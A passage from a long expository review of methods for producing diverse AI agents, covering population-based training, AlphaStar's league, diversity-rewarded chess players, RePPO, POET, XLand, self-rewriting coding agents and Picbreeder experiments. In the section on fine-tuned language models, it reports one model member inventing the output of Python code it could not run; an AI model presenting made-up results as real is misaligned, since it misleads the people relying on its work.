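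| 2 | A, 15 | B, 19 | C, 20 | B, 18 | E, 17 | B, C, E |
| 3 | C, 24 | B, 23 | C, 26 | B, 25 | E, 22 | B, C |
| 4 | C, 30 | B, 27 | C, 31 | B, 29 | C, 32 | B, C |
| 5 | C, 36 | C, 37 | C, 35 | B, 34 | C, 38 | C |

B led after the first round but still died out. No step adds a founder or brings one back, so the number of founders can never rise. Even if all the learners were equally good, chance differences in their scores would eventually leave only one lineage.

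Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments, one on Atari games and one on image generation. In both, every final agent descended from a single initial agent, although several lineages had survived for a long time. Copies diverge because they continue training with different hyperparameters and experience. But they share all the training from before the copy, and Ravanbakhsh's team found that language models disagree less the later in training they separate. Population-based training therefore probably produces less variety than training the same number of networks separately with different seeds.

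Giving learners extra points for behaving unlike the others would change which ones survive. D might have lasted beyond the first round despite its score of 9, and a new copy of B would have earned almost no extra points. Developers can also protect variety by giving learners different jobs, as DeepMind did when training AlphaStar.

### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. The game's strategies can form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that trains only against itself may learn to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then return to rock without getting better overall. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) adds that ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on the strategies that are easiest to improve. An agent that has mastered ground troops will do worse when it first tries aircraft, so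 it tends to abandon aircraft before learning to use them.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the remedy, a league of twelve learning agents with three roles:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, learn to beat every opponent. They meet an opponent more often if they tend to lose to it.
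- Three main exploiters play only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters look for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

Training regularly added frozen copies of the agents to the league as opponents, and the league had almost 900 players after 44 days. The researchers also periodically reset the exploiters to their starting weights so they could discover new specialised strategies. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. In a smaller experiment on one map, the main agents reached a rating of 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds.

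The league's players differed in strategy as well as skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) analysed their results against one another and found that cycles began to emerge as exploiters joined. If the players had differed only in skill, there would have been no cycles, because the stronger would have beaten the weaker. However, the league's 900 strategies varied in value. When Vinyals and colleagues calculated which mixture of players would be hardest to exploit, it consisted mostly of recent ones, and newer players had largely overtaken the older ones.

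Much of this variety also came from people. Every agent started as a network that had learned to imitate human games and already played better than 84% of active players. Reinforcement learning then penalized the agents for moving away from the imitator's choices, and rewarded some of them for following an opening taken from a human game. In the one-map experiment, removing the human data cut the rating from 1,540 to 149. DeepMind wrote that even a diverse league would have almost no chance of finding successful strategies in such a complex game without prior knowledge. With human strategies to start from, the league could refine them and eventually play in ways that surprised professionals.

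*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later improved the exploiters by giving each one a goal to pursue, which made them much better at spotting weaknesses in the main agent and the league.

### Ten chess players in one network

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) directly rewarded players for differing from one another. They trained AZ_db, a version of AlphaZero that represents a team of ten chess players with a single network. An extra input, the latent variable, selects the player and can change both the move probabilities and the estimate of who is winning.

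Player 0 receives a reward only for the result of the game. The other nine also receive a diversity reward. The system keeps a record of how often each player has each type of piece on each square, together with its castling rights, and finds the teammate with the most similar record. It then rewards the player for reaching positions that are more typical of its own record than of that teammate's. The strength of this reward is multiplied by

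1 − (distance to that teammate ÷ target distance)³.

At half the target distance, the multiplier is 0.875, which pushes the two players apart. At the target distance it is zero, so the player can focus on winning. At 1.2 times the target distance it is about −0.73, which pulls them back together. This limit is meant to stop players from becoming so different that they play worse chess.

Zahavy's team compared AZ_db with an ordinary AlphaZero trained on the same total number of games. The two played from 74 opening positions that a grandmaster had chosen because they favour one side, so that fewer games would end in draws. The researchers averaged the results over 500 repetitions.

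| How AZ_db chose its player | Win rate | Elo advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Always player 0 | 54.25% | 29.6 |
| By each player's record in other games from the same opening | 57.18% | 50.3 |
| Perfect choice in hindsight | 58.6% | 60.3 |

About 30 of the 50 Elo points thus came from player 0 alone, which never received a diversity reward. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that it benefited from more varied training games and from playing its teammates. Choosing between players added about 21 points, which shows that the players had different strengths. However, the choice relied on hundreds of earlier games against the same opponent from the same opening, and AZ_db would not have such a record for an unfamiliar opening.

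### Puzzles and opening repertoires

Chess puzzles are a better test of whether the players think differently, because the players never trained on them. Zahavy's team used positions that people had collected or composed because chess programs fail to solve them. Each player searched the position separately, and the system chose one player's answer mainly by how highly that player's search rated the position.

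In the largest experiment, this choice solved 9.16% more of a 200-puzzle set called Hard Talkchess than player 0 did. The gain was 1.67% on a set from the website Lichess and close to zero on the other three sets. Perfect choice would have raised the gain on Hard Talkchess to 15.79%, because often a player on the team found the correct answer but the system could not identify it.

Extra attempts alone could have produced some of this gain. To control for this on the Lichess puzzles, the researchers gave the best single player as many separate searches as the team had players. The varied team still solved more puzzles at every team size and search budget they tested, so its players had different blind spots and not just different random errors.

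Using different training seeds also helped. Three ordinary AlphaZeros trained with different seeds solved more puzzles together than one did, and three AZ_db teams solved more still. But that comparison favours AZ_db, because each team had five players, making 15 players against three. The stronger argument for the diversity reward is that training a whole AZ_db team takes about as much compute as training one AlphaZero, while training three seeds takes three times as much.

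These gains look small compared with the effect of changing the training data. In the smaller version of the experiment, ordinary AlphaZero solved 11.76% of one difficult set and 3.64% of another. When the researchers started its training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, it solved 76.47% and 96.23%. The diversity reward is useful mainly when nobody knows in advance which positions a program will handle badly.

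The players also developed different opening repertoires. Player 5 tended to advance its g-pawn and place a bishop behind it. Player 3 castled later than most and occasionally queenside. Player 0 was the best overall but was not the best in any single opening. Player 2 had the best results with White, and Player 9 had the best results with Black.

Over a whole game, these repertoires are different strategies for winning. But all ten players choose each move by looking ahead in the same way, with the same network, so they are far more alike than AlphaZero and the older Stockfish were. Nine of the players also had slightly different goals, because training rewarded them for where they put their pieces as well as for winning.

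The players' priors (the network's initial move probabilities) seem to differ less than the moves they play. Zahavy's team counted how many different moves the ten players chose in each of 3,233 opening positions. The average was 2.45 with 400 simulations of look-ahead, as in training. It was 1.26 with one simulation, which leaves the decision mostly to the priors, and 1.65 with 100,000. The latent variable apparently changed the network's first choice in only a minority of positions, and searching with 100,000 simulations removed many of the differences that appeared with 400.

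### Soft QD

AZ_db spreads its players without a grid of cells. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) develops a general objective for doing this, called Soft QD. It treats each solution as a light in the behaviour space. The light's brightness equals the solution's quality and fades with distance. The Soft QD score takes the strongest light reaching each point and adds up these values over the whole space. Two bright lights in the same place illuminate little more than one, so a population scores well when its members are good and spread out.

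Calculating that total exactly is impractical, so Hedayatian and Nikolaidis derived a simpler lower bound. Leaving out a constant, it is

sum of all qualities − sum over all pairs of √(fᵢ × fⱼ) × exp(−d² ÷ ℓ²),

where fᵢ and fⱼ are the qualities of the two solutions in a pair, d is the distance between their behaviours, and ℓ sets how far the repulsion reaches. Suppose two solutions have qualities of 9 and 4, and ℓ is 1. If they behave identically, the objective is 13 − 6 = 7. At a distance of 1 it rises to 10.8, and at a distance of 2 to 12.9. Training can raise it by improving either solution or by moving them apart.

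The penalty depends on quality, so two poor solutions hardly repel each other. They can first learn the task and then spread out. Unlike a grid, the population doesn't have to grow with every added descriptor.

As *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) explains, optimising this objective directly with gradients requires quality and behaviour to be differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how a small change in the weights would alter each of them. This is possible for some image generators, but usually not for a game or a robot simulator.

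### Turning repulsion into a reward

*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RePPO, that avoids this requirement. RePPO builds on PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs only sampled experience and a reward. Each policy (the network that chooses an agent's actions) learns from its own attempts, while the rest of the population affects its reward.

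The method works with descriptors that add up signals from individual steps. For a walking robot, the signal might be whether the left foot is touching the ground. Adding a reward for that signal makes the robot keep the foot down more, and subtracting one makes it lift the foot more. RePPO therefore needs only to work out how large this extra reward should be. For policy k and one neighbour i, the Soft QD formula gives

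push = (2√(fₖ × fᵢ) ÷ ℓ²) × exp(−d² ÷ ℓ²) × (bₖ − bᵢ),

where b is the policy's descriptor. Suppose again that the qualities are 9 and 4 and ℓ is 1. If the first policy keeps its left foot down 60% of the time and the second 50%, the push is 12 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 1.19. The first policy gets an extra reward of 1.19 for each step with the left foot down, and the second loses 1.19. RePPO then rescales and caps these amounts, and recalculates them as the policies change.

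The exact formula also changes the weight of the task reward. If 32 equally good policies all behave alike, as can nearly happen early in training, that weight becomes 1 − 31 ÷ 2 = −14.5, and each policy earns a reward for doing worse at the task. In a test on a simulated humanoid, every run with the exact weight collapsed, and the best policy scored 282 on average, compared with 8,336 when the researchers fixed the weight at 1, as RePPO does.

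### Walking robots and Atari games

Hedayatian's team compared RePPO with the same system without repulsion, which amounts to training the same number of policies with different seeds. The descriptors for the walking robots recorded the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. In the Atari game Seaquest, they recorded the horizontal position and depth of the submarine the player steers.

The table gives the effective number of behaviours, which ranges from 1, if all the policies behave identically, to the population size, if their behaviours are all far apart. The best scores cover all policies, but the other figures exclude those that performed very poorly.

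| Task | Behaviours, seeds only | Behaviours, RePPO | Mean score, seeds only | Mean score, RePPO | Best score, seeds only | Best score, RePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 32 policies | 1.10 | 1.82 | 3,683 | 3,011 | 4,339 | 4,090 |
| HalfCheetah, 32 policies | 1.04 | 6.02 | 9,125 | 4,419 | 10,185 | 9,536 |
| Humanoid, 32 policies | 1.28 | 6.38 | 6,744 | 6,130 | 8,601 | 8,190 |
| Walker2D, 32 policies | 1.15 | 4.59 | 6,191 | 4,035 | 7,624 | 7,764 |
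| Seaquest, 8 policies | 1.50 | 4.33 | 1,469 | 1,855 | 1,907 | 3,382 |

By this measure, 32 seeds produced little more than one way of walking. RePPO produced several, but its average speed was slightly lower for Humanoid and much lower for HalfCheetah. Some archive-based methods found more behaviours on Ant and Walker2D, but their policies scored lower on average. RePPO had the highest product of mean score and number of behaviours on all four walking tasks.

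The Ant task also shows how a search can satisfy a descriptor without finding a useful strategy. Before the researchers removed weak policies, some archives looked far more diverse than RePPO's population, but many of the robots in them were standing almost still and holding different legs off the ground.

Seaquest provides the best evidence that repulsion can uncover a new strategy. Every policy trained without repulsion patrolled near the sea floor. Repulsion pushed some of RePPO's policies into shallower water, and in four of five runs the best of these stayed just below the surface and outscored every policy trained without repulsion. But depth was a fortunate choice of descriptor. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the descriptors recorded which parts of the maze the player cleared first, RePPO raised the number of behaviours from 2.30 to 3.38, but its best score was slightly lower.

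### Fine-tuning language models to differ

The same team used RePPO to fine-tune two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Granite-4.1-3B. This was the first use of quality-diversity reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models. Each population had five members that shared one frozen model, and each member had its own adapter of extra trainable weights. The team trained them on 5,584 competition-style maths problems, with a reward for each correct answer.

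Four descriptors measured each solution:

- Code: the share of characters inside code blocks.
- Verification: the number of self-checks, such as "let me double-check", per 1,000 words.
- Symbols: the share of the text set as mathematical notation.
- Markdown: the share of lines formatted as lists, headings or tables.

Incorrect solutions got a neutral value on all four, so a member couldn't earn a diversity reward by writing wrong answers in an unusual style.

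The researchers tested the populations on 1,447 other problems. They also trained a simple classifier to identify which member had written a solution. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Coverage in this table is the share of problems that at least one attempt solved, when each member made either one or eight attempts.

| Population | Average accuracy | Effective number of styles | Author identified | Coverage, 5 attempts | Coverage, 40 attempts |
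|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, seeds only | 42.3% | 1.04 | 41% | 58.9% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3, RePPO | 41.3% | 1.85 | 82% | 58.8% | 71.5% |
| Granite, seeds only | 56.0% | 1.03 | 53% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| Granite, RePPO | 55.0% | 2.57 | 81% | 70.7% | 79.1% |

RePPO clearly made the members write differently, and it reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point. Prompting the original models to adopt five styles worked much worse. It never produced more than 1.11 effective styles, and it reduced Qwen3's accuracy from 32.0% to about 27.5%.

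But the members differed almost entirely in style. If they had learned different ways of solving problems, the population should have solved some problems that the seeds-only population missed, yet coverage was practically the same. Hedayatian and colleagues also conclude that the differences were mostly in presentation, not strategy.

The solutions they print support this conclusion. One problem asks how many ways six girls and two boys can sit in a row if the boys sit together. Every member treated the boys as a single block, counted the arrangements of seven items and doubled the result. One Qwen3 member put Python code in 92% of its solutions, almost always after solving the problem in prose. It could not run the code, so it made up the output, which only half the time matched what the program would have printed.

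Of the descriptors, verification comes closest to measuring strategy, because checking an answer can change it. One Granite member confirmed the seating answer by counting the arrangements another way. In other solutions, the self-checks only repeated the same calculation, but they earned the same diversity reward. Members also occasionally differed in method. Asked for the area of a triangle with sides of 5, 5 and 6, four of the five Qwen3 members used Heron's formula, which needs only the side lengths, while the fifth worked out the height. This may have been chance, since none of the descriptors measured the choice of method.

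RePPO could in principle reward differences in method, because it accepts descriptors that are known only once a solution is complete. A language model might read each correct solution and record whether it used induction, contradiction or direct calculation, much as GPT-5 sorted proofs by approach for Kirsten's team. Hedayatian's team suggests learning descriptors from data or from people's preferences, but has not yet tested either with language models.

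## Open-ended learning

The chess and walking populations each trained on one fixed task. Once such a population has found the good ways to do its task, it has little left to discover. Open-ended learning tries to remove that limit by letting new problems appear along with the systems that solve them.

### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, such as images or successive versions of a game player, and the observer tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let E(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artefact T after seeing the first t artefacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

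- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is an artefact T′ further on for which E(t, T′) is greater than E(t, T).
- Learnability: seeing more of the sequence helps, so E(t′, T) is less than E(t, T) whenever t′ lies between t and T.

Suppose an observer has watched ten versions of a chess program and predicts later ones with an expected error of 5 for version 20 and 8 for version 30. Version 30 is harder to predict than version 20, as novelty requires. If watching five more versions cuts the expected error for version 20 to 3, the sequence is also learnable, at least so far.

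A television showing random static fails the test because the observer soon learns how often each brightness occurs, and after that no frame is harder to predict than any other. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary new channels fails for the opposite reason, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, meets Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. As it trained, it kept finding winning moves that human experts would have thought unlikely. People could study those moves and do better against it, but a later version would still beat them. A language model trained on a fixed body of text doesn't meet the definition for any observer who can model that text, because the observer eventually runs out of things to learn. They allow that such a model might meet it as part of a larger system that checks its output against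 some outside standard.

A system can be open-ended only for a time. AdA, a DeepMind agent that trains on a space of 25 billion task variants, shows new abilities for about a month and then levels off.

None of this requires variety at any one moment. AlphaGo's versions differ from one another, but they form a single line of improvement, so the obvious choice is to keep only the last one. Ken Stanley, the co-inventor of novelty search, defines open-endedness in a way that does require such variety. In Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), he describes it as a divergent search that keeps producing interesting discoveries indefinitely. The divergence is the important part for anyone who wants a population of AIs that think differently.

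### POET: a walker for every obstacle course

The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, diverges in this sense. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, used it to create obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot and to train a separate neural network for each course. A network earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or using a lot of force, and loses 100 for falling. POET starts with one untrained network on flat ground and then repeats these steps:

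1. Choose courses whose agents score at least 200, and mutate them, for instance by widening the gaps or raising the stumps.
2. Discard any new course that is too hard or too easy. An agent must score between 50 and 300 on it, a rule known as a minimal criterion. Courses unlike the earlier ones get priority.
3. Train each agent further on its own course.
4. Periodically try the other agents on each course. If one of them does better than the resident agent, it takes over.

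Up to 20 courses are active at once, and the oldest leave to make room.

Wang's team then trained new networks directly on courses that POET had generated and solved. A score of 230 counted as success. In five attempts at each course, the best scores were 17.9 on one with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The networks had learned to walk up to an obstacle and stand still, which avoids the penalty for falling.

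A gradual curriculum did better. It began on flat ground and raised the difficulty step by step towards one of POET's courses, with as much training as POET had used to get there. It often reached the easiest class of target courses but consistently fell short of the two harder classes.

These comparisons favour POET somewhat, because the researchers chose the courses after POET had solved them. POET can't aim at a course picked in advance, and it might never reach some courses that direct training would solve. But the directly trained networks fell far short on these courses. When the researchers switched off transfer between courses, POET solved none of the courses in its most difficult class, which suggests that transfer explains the gap.

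One transfer shows how training on a different course can improve an agent on its original one. An agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch, which worked well enough there that it had no need to stand. When POET created a new course by adding small stumps, a copy of the agent kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching agent and eventually scored 349. With the same amount of training, the crouching gait reached only 309.

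### XLand: many games, one agent

DeepMind's XLand also generates its own tasks, on a much larger scale. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) describes it as a 3D world with movable objects and up to three players. A program generates the landscape and combines simple conditions into goals. For example, a player's goal might be to stand near a yellow sphere while either holding a purple one or watching an opponent. The other players are also part of the task, since the same goal is harder against a better opponent.

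The system changed the training tasks as the agents improved, and the team used population-based training to adjust how it chose them. Each new generation of agents first learned to imitate the previous one, then trained with different objectives. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve. It could play hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which had appeared in its training.

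Stooke and colleagues designed their measure of progress to reward breadth. For each game, they divided an agent's score by the best score they thought achievable, then looked only at the lower half of the agent's results. A specialist that gets 100% on four games out of ten and 0% on the other six has a higher average (40%) than a generalist that gets 30% on all ten. But the lower half of the specialist's results is all zeros, so the generalist ranks higher on their measure.

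POET and XLand both vary the problems. POET keeps a separate solver for each one, while XLand trains a single solver to handle them all. Varied tasks produce varied agents only if something keeps the agents separate. The XLand agent may well have several strategies, such as experimenting until it finds a rewarding arrangement of objects, but copies of it would all share one prior, like the robots with identical maps of gaits.

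Even POET's variety is less certain than it looks, because Wang's team measured how much the courses differed and inferred that the walkers had learned different gaits. All of the walkers descend from one network. In each run, POET tested a course's agent against those from other courses about 19,000 times, and in roughly half of these tests one of the others replaced it. As in population-based training, this copying makes the agents more alike, although training on different courses then makes them diverge again. A direct test would put every walker on the same unfamiliar courses and compare where they fell.

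### Agents that rewrite their own code

More recent systems apply the idea of an archive to AI agents that write software. Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The harness is also software, so the agent can edit it.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents, and is more likely to pick those with high scores or few offspring. The parent reads the records of its failures, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even when it scores worse than its parent.

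After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two simpler versions did worse. One always built on the latest agent instead of keeping an archive, and the other used the original agent to make all the changes. The archive helped because progress was uneven. Among the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, the score twice fell below the parent's before rising to a new high.

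The branches differ in strategy. Some agents learned to view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and others learned to make several attempts and have a model choose among them. But the language model never changed, so every branch had the same priors. The search found better ways of using a language model, and these carried over to a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting harness solved 19.0% of problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

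Later systems change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants to guide evolution. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit its own self-modification procedure, which was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, asked how many problems such a population can solve that its best member can't. In one run of an earlier method, the number of test problems solved by at least one agent was 9 higher, out of 60, than the number solved by the best single agent, a gap of 15 percentage points. Some of the gap could be luck, because a dozen attempts by identical agents would also solve more problems than one attempt. The rest would come from real differences in what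 the agents could do.

Yan's team tried to close the gap between the population and its best member. Their method compares the records of all the agents that tried a problem, looks for what separated success from failure, and uses this to improve one parent. On one problem, 10 of 17 attempts had ended without changing the code, so the method gave the next agent a check for an empty answer and a limited number of tries at repairing it. The method's best agents solved 72.1% of the SWE-bench problems and 96.7% of Polyglot, 3.2 and 5.9 percentage points more than the earlier method's. The gap shrank by 30% on SWE-bench and almost vanished on Polyglot.

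So one agent could absorb much of what had been spread across many, as a single language model did with the ensemble that Kim's team trained. If agents all run on the same model and differ only in their tools and procedures, little prevents the best agent from collecting them all, and developers who want the strongest agent have good reason to let it.

### Picbreeder

The classic example of open-ended search is Picbreeder, a website that Stanley and students built in 2007, where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, clicked on the most appealing, and got a new set of mutated versions. Visitors could repeat this as many times as they liked, then publish a result for others to continue from. The site had no overall goal. Stanley once started from a picture that looked something like an alien face and, several generations later, found a picture of a racing car.

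Each picture came from a small neural network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. The NEAT algorithm mutated these networks, starting with simple ones and occasionally adding units and connections. Most such networks draw shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of recognisable images, including skulls, butterflies and apples. Ordinary evolutionary search generally fails to find these images again, even when its fitness score rewards resemblance to them. Resemblance is a deceptive objective here because the intermediate pictures often look nothing like the final one.

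### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, used Picbreeder to test whether the path a search takes affects what it finds. They took the network that generates a well-known skull image and rearranged it into regular layers without changing what it computed. Then they gave a second network the same layout, started it from random weights, and trained it in the usual way to give each pixel the right colour, which produced a skull that looked identical to the first.

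The networks were very different internally. Each unit produces a value for every pixel, so its activity can be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry persists from the early layers to the last, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units form a patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final layer.

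Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made it wink. In the trained network, changing any weight only distorted the picture. They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network encodes one idea, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, in large models as well as small ones.

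They attribute the difference to the order in which features were discovered. The skull's ancestors in Picbreeder became symmetrical early and looked like a face before they looked like a skull, so each new feature built on the last. The trained network was optimized directly to reproduce the finished picture, and nothing in that process rewarded learning symmetry first.

Comparing outputs could not reveal this difference, since the two networks agree on every pixel. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such cases as equivalent under observation but not under intervention. The difference might matter when a network has to learn something new. If both had to learn to draw a smiling skull from a few pixels, the Picbreeder network would probably draw the smile on both sides and the other might not, which would be a difference in priors. Yang and Park found something similar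 in their city models, which had similar losses but internal maps that generalised very differently. However, Kumar and colleagues only altered weights by hand and did not give the two networks a new task to learn.

The small sample is another reason for caution. Each network draws a single picture, and the paper analyses only three in detail. It illustrates only some of the weights, though the researchers published the full set and say the examples are representative. The comparison also changes several things at once: in Picbreeder, people chose the parents, there was no fixed target, and NEAT grew the networks from a simple start. An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley separates some of these factors. When NEAT evolved networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets, the resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that a fixed target causes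 some of the fracturing, but a larger network isn't necessarily a fractured one.

The evidence from language models is weaker still. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. It may have had separate procedures for the two cases. GPT-4 gets both right, which could mean that it has one general procedure or just more specialized ones.

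Even if the hypothesis is correct, the two skull networks differ mainly in how well they are organised. A developer who wanted varied priors would need several networks that organise the same knowledge well but in different ways, as a result of different histories, but the experiment compares only one good history with one bad one.

### Picbreeder without people

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, in place of its visitors. Most of the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, an agent looked at 100 images from a shared archive and either picked one to continue from or started afresh. It then chose parents for 20 generations and published one result. Other copies of the model rated the published images. The team repeated each 2,000-session experiment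 six times.

They varied three things:

- Noise: with a set probability, a random choice replaced the agent's own choice of parent or settings.
- Memory: an agent could see between none and all of the earlier steps in its session.
- Personality: each session could begin with a trait that another model had written, such as "You act like a bored teenager trying to break the system boundaries."

The table compares the results with the human archive. Object match is higher when more of 1,824 common objects have a good likeness in the archive. The two measures of spread use embeddings of the images and of their model-written captions. Tree balance is low when most images descend from a few favourites. The standard agents remembered one earlier step and had no added noise or personality.

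| Who chose | Object match | Visual spread | Spread of meaning | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agents | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 25% random choices | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Memory of 10 steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
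| Chance alone | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

The standard agents kept returning to the same images and filled their archives with dozens of near-copies, often of foxes or fish bones. A moderate amount of noise made the images more varied, but the agents still mostly returned to the same ones, as the low tree balance shows. Agents without memory published duplicates, and remembering one step largely prevented this. But agents that remembered ten steps became fixated, and several runs produced many almost photographic images of soda cans seen from above. Agents that remembered the whole session recovered most of the lost variety, but their prompt also told them not to publish anything redundant, so memory may not have caused the improvement.

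Personalities helped only when there were many of them. With ten, each agent tended to stay in its own part of the archive. One that was looking for the red of terracotta published a long series of plain red squares. With a thousand, an agent would seldom find its own earlier work among the 100 images it was shown, and Earle's team suggest that having to start from another agent's work led it to explore new areas.

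With a thousand personalities, the agents' score for spread of meaning matched people's, but neither measure distinguishes an imaginative archive from a noisy one. Between 10% and 20% of the images in those archives were noisy, mostly grey patterns that depicted nothing. The captioning model may have described them in many different ways, which would inflate the score. Choices made entirely at random also produced about as much spread as the standard agents did, as the bottom rows of the table show.

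The family trees show more clearly what people did differently from the agents. Both archives contain a car. People reached theirs by way of a face, an eye and a frog, while the agents went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then the car. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* concludes that people are better at noticing a lucky accident, refining it and then making a larger leap.

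However, the comparison isn't entirely fair to the agents. The prompt told them to evolve images that resemble familiar objects, although Sakana AI presents the experiment as a test of creativity when nobody tells the agents what to create. It also fixed the length of a session, whereas human sessions ran from one generation to 765. When the agents were free to stop whenever they liked, they had published one small variation after another.

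It is also unclear whether a better model would close the gap. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and tended to fill the archive with mushrooms. Assigning the agents to a mixture of Gemini models also gave a poorer object match than using 2.5 Pro alone. A thousand one-line personalities on a single model are a poor substitute for the thousands of people who used the original site.

Some of the agents also evolved a skull, which let Earle's team repeat part of the test that Kumar and colleagues had used. Changing the network's weights altered the image smoothly and usually left it looking like a skull, though no single weight opened the mouth or closed an eye. The comparison is loose because this skull was different and cruder. But the agents used NEAT too, and their network was much less fractured than the conventionally trained one. Growing a network from a simple start may therefore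 explain part of the orderly structure that Kumar and colleagues found, regardless of who selects the images.

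## Evolving with and among language models

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a language model to write each change to an agent's code. Many evolutionary searches now use language models this way, as the variation operator. Language models can also be the candidates in a search that combines several of them into new models and keeps those with different abilities.

### From random mutation to AlphaEvolve

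Random mutation works badly on computer code because it usually breaks the program, whereas a small change to a neural network's weights usually has a small effect. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) instead used a language model to make the changes, trained on programmers' edits from GitHub, a site for sharing code. Given a file and a short description of an edit, the model wrote the edit.

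In one test, the researchers planted up to five bugs in a short function and allowed a single mutation to repair it. The language model could fix all five bugs, but random mutation never did in 100,000 attempts because it would have had to make five correct changes at once.

They then used the model inside MAP-Elites to design walking robots made of masses and springs. Each candidate was a Python program that built a robot, and the descriptors were the robot's height, width and mass. Each search started from one of four hand-written programs and tried about a million mutations. Most searches filled the grid of 1,728 cells, although the model had seen no such robots in its training. One starting program led to better robots on average, and another filled the grid sooner.

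AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies the same idea to mathematics and engineering. A language model rewrites some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator runs and scores each new program (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system maintains variety with MAP-Elites or with islands, which are subpopulations that evolve separately. The MAP-Elites descriptors can be features such as a program's length or complexity, which reveal little about its method.

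It isn't clear how much the evolutionary part adds. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Sampling programs independently and keeping the best one matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Sampling in batches, with some earlier working programs in the prompt, matched or beat it on six. Gideoni et al. ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the ranking is rough.

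On one problem, where the goal is to find the lowest possible bound, a person's decision about what to search made more difference than the choice of search method. All the methods improved the known result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem by hand to allow a wider class of solutions, all the methods reached 0.3482.

### The habits of a single model

When the candidates in a search become alike, either selection or mutation could be the cause. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection to isolate mutation. They had a language model mutate a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. The programs steered an agent around a grid with instructions such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left". To separate structure from detail, they replaced the specific actions, directions and sensors with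 placeholders, leaving a skeleton. Changing "turn left" to "turn right" makes a new program with the same skeleton.

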